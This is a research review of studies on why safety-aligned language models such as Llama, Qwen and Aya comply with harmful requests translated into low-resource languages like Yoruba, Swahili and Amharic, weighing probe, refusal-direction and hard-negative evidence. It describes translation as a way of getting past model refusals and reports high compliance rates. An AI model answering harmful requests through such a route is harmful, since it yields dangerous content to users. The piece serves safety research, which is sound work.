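Translating a harmful request into another language is sometimes enough to get a model to answer it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful prompts into 13 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 3.5% in German and 82.9% in Yoruba, a low-resource language (one with little text available for training).

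When a model answers a harmful request in a low-resource language, it may not have recognised the harm, or it may have recognised it and still not refused, as with jailbreaks. Wang, Wang and colleagues thought weaker recognition was the more likely explanation, because harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct clusters outside English. However, in Llama, their measure of separation was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), even though Llama refused almost all harmful prompts in German.

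*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reached the opposite conclusion in June 2026, that models represent harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it. Across three models and 23 languages, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. A harmfulness direction computed from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages, mostly with an AUROC above 0.85. But the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, so they differed from the harmful ones in many ways besides harmfulness.

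### Probes in 18 languages

In *Minionese* (July 2026), Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra compared harmful requests with more closely matched harmless ones. They had a language model replace the harmful phrase in each of 385 AdvBench requests, so that, for example, a request for a letter inciting violence against a group became a request for one encouraging peace and support. They then translated both versions into 17 other languages and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual chat model.

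With plain translation, Llama's average compliance rose from about 8% in the best-resourced languages to over 70% in the two lowest-resource tiers. A reply counted as compliance if a classifier did not label it a refusal. The researchers excluded very short replies and replies in the wrong language, but a fluent answer to a misunderstood request would still count as compliance.

They trained a separate probe for each language and layer, then compared the probes' directions with the English ones:

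| Tier | Languages | Probe AUROC | Angle to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French | At least 0.85 | 40–65° |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese | At least 0.85 | In between |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili | At least 0.85 | In between |
| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese | Lower; near chance in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu | 85–90° |

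The gap between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it is clearest in Swahili. Qwen complied with 96% of the harmful requests in Swahili and Aya with 95%, although probes could still distinguish these requests from their harmless versions. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models usually represent the harm, but that the resulting refusal signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. In the lowest-resource languages, the harm signal also breaks down.

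As with the earlier change from "bomb" to "bread", a Swahili probe could succeed just by detecting words for violence or theft.

### Are the harm signals different in each language?

The angles in the table are principal angles, which generalise the angle between two directions to subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. It is 0° if the subspaces share a direction and 90° if they are orthogonal. A 40° angle corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.77, a 65° angle to 0.42 and an 85° angle to 0.09.

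Ifebi and colleagues infer that languages do not share one harmfulness subspace. Some of the difference between the probes is probably noise, because each had at most 770 prompts to fit thousands of weights. Two English probes trained on different prompts would also differ, and the distance between them would be the right baseline. The Yoruba and Zulu probes do little better than chance, so their directions are mostly noise and would be nearly perpendicular to the English one whatever the model represents.

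The angles also compare each language's harm signal with the English harm signal, not with the refusal direction, so they can't show by themselves that a signal fails to reach refusal. More direct evidence comes from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along the main English refusal direction, which was near zero for Swahili and the Tier 4 languages in all three models.

### What "mixed" means

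Ifebi and colleagues sorted the failures in each language and layer into three types. In an upstream failure, the harm signal is too weak to trigger refusal. In a downstream failure, the model represents the harm but something suppresses the refusal signal. In a mixed failure, both signals are weakened.

Most failures were mixed in all three models. A few in Tier 4 were upstream, and none were downstream. But when Ifebi and colleagues interpret these results, they describe mixed failures as cases where the harm signal is present and the refusal signal falls short, which is closer to a downstream failure. By their original definition, mixed failures involve weaker recognition as well as weaker refusal.

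Another result fits their explanation poorly. If refusal fails because it receives too little harm signal, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. The two signals were positively correlated in Qwen (0.53) but negatively correlated in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79).

*Minionese* contains no interventions, but other studies have tested whether models can still refuse in these languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added the English refusal direction to Qwen2.5 14B. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The model can therefore refuse in both languages if something triggers refusal. This doesn't show that it recognises the harm, since adding the direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

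*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* describes a more selective intervention, which added the harmfulness direction only when a small classifier reading the model's activations judged the prompt harmful. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, average refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate harmful from harmless prompts, at least when the harmless ones come from Alpaca. In Amharic, however, Qwen failed to refuse 52% of harmful prompts even after the classifier had flagged them and the method had added the direction.

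### Harmless prompts that look harmful

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, September 2026) tests whether such results depend on which harmless prompts are used. The easy comparison uses harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. The hard one uses XSTest, in which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made the 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible. Prompt length alone separates harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.69 in the easy comparison, but only 0.53 in the hard one.

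Balani and Panda trained probes only on English and tested them on translations into nine languages. Averaging their results within each tier gives these AUROCs:

| Languages | Qwen2.5 7B, easy | Qwen2.5 7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| High-resource (French, Spanish, Mandarin) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
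| Mid-resource (Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi) | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.978 |
| Low-resource (Swahili, Telugu, Amharic) | 0.989 | 0.713 | 0.957 | 0.706 |

Harm seems almost as recognisable in low-resource languages as in English on the easy comparison. On the hard comparison, the probes lose much of their accuracy in Swahili and Telugu and are close to chance in Amharic (0.56 in Qwen and 0.55 in Aya).

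The best layer for the English probe is also later for XSTest than for the easy comparison. It moves from layer 13 to layer 23 of 28 in Qwen, and from layer 3 to layer 20 of 32 in Aya. Layer 3 is so early that the probe probably relies on style or vocabulary in the easy comparison. Separating XSTest's prompts takes more computation, as one would expect if it depends on their meaning.

This choice of comparison can change the explanation for a low refusal rate. In the 23-language study, Qwen2.5 7B refused only 23% of harmful Swahili prompts. A probe AUROC of 0.99 would suggest that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse. If the AUROC is 0.79, weaker recognition could explain much of the failure. Resetting a threshold, the remedy suggested by the easy comparison, would then help much less, because harmful and harmless scores overlap.

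### How much of the drop is due to recognition?

Poor translation could also produce the pattern. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and scored how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same score, but Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, compared with 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Poor translation overall is therefore an unlikely explanation. XSTest is unusually sensitive to small errors, though, because a single word can separate a safe prompt from an unsafe one. If a translator loses the safe sense of "kill" in a question about software, the label becomes wrong even though most of the sentence still matches the original.

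How models split words into tokens may also matter. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, compared with about one in Mandarin. Once Balani and Panda accounted for tokenization and translation quality, the effect of a language's resources was no longer statistically significant. Nine languages are too few to separate these causes, and Hindi has a small drop even though Qwen uses as many tokens for it as for Amharic.

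The hard and easy tests differ in more than their harmless prompts. The harmful prompts change from AdvBench to XSTest, and the layer moves from 13 to 23. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, found that languages share safety-related features most in the middle layers, although none of their eight languages is low-resource. An English probe might transfer worse at layer 23 than at layer 13 even on the same prompts. Running both comparisons at both layers would show whether it does.

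Another problem with the hard test is that the probes were trained on the English originals of the same prompts used, in translation, to test them. This overlap could help the probes most in languages where the model represents a translation much like its original, so part of the decline may reflect weaker matching between languages in general, not just for harm.

### Can both findings be right?

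Ifebi and colleagues trained a probe in each language, so a high score means that the probe can detect harm, or something that accompanies it, in that language. A high score in Balani and Panda's study also requires the signal to point in roughly the same direction as in English.

Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts differ by (2, 0) in English and by (0.4, 2) in Swahili. An English probe uses only the first coordinate, so in Swahili it detects a fifth of the difference it detects in English. A Swahili probe can also use the second coordinate and may separate the prompts perfectly. The hard test could then give a poor result even though the model still distinguishes harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones. Balani and Panda's evidence shows that the English signal transfers less well, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that the representation itself degrades.

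The difference may matter less for refusal. If refusal depends only on the first coordinate, a strong Swahili signal along the second won't trigger it. Whether to call this bypassed refusal or weakened recognition depends on whether a signal that can't trigger refusal counts as recognition.

The studies agree most about the languages with the least data, where harm is hard to detect in the model's representations. They are harder to reconcile on Swahili, which Ifebi and colleagues put in Tier 3 and Balani and Panda call low-resource. Training Swahili probes on hard Swahili comparisons would resolve the disagreement by showing whether the harm signal has changed direction (high AUROC) or recognition is weak (low AUROC).

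Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) also found poor transfer from English in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, using prompts that native speakers had corrected. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and safe prompts remained in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, less than 10% remained, except for Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The figure for Swahili in Qwen2.5 was about −1%, which seems to contradict Balani and Panda's easy AUROC of 0.99, possibly because Oppong and colleagues used raw activations, which a few very large coordinates can dominate, while Balani and Panda rescaled theirs.

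### Does the model understand the request?

A model can't recognise the harm in a request it doesn't understand. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models' understanding by asking them to summarise the harmful goal of each prompt in English. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals from English prompts, but 10.0 to 48.4% from prompts in four lower-resource languages. Other groups of models did better, at 60.1 to 94.7%.

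Low scores on harm probes may therefore reflect a general failure to understand the prompts, at least in models of the size that most of these studies use. This isn't the whole explanation, because Oppong and colleagues describe a case in which Mistral complied with a harmful request and answered in coherent Swahili. Sorting prompts by whether the model can summarise them, before measuring harmfulness, would separate failures to understand a request from failures to recognise that it is harmful.

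### Kinds of harm

Neither *Minionese* nor the hard-negative study breaks its results down by policy category. Ifebi and colleagues say they built their harmfulness subspaces from probes for several harm categories, but the only categories are "all" and "unknown". Their angles therefore can't show whether hate speech and weapons share a signal in one language but not in another.

Only *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* breaks down its results by kind of harm. It tested its classifiers on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Information hazards were the hardest group to classify for all three models, while direct malicious uses were easier. Prompts involving privacy leaks, misleading information and excessive reliance on chatbots caused most of the errors. The paper suggests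 that these prompts are less explicit than many requests about weapons or illegal acts.

That would make some categories harder to detect in any language. Testing whether a lack of training data affects these categories more than others would require prompts from the same categories in English and in each lower-resource language, along with matched harmless prompts, which IndoSafety lacks.
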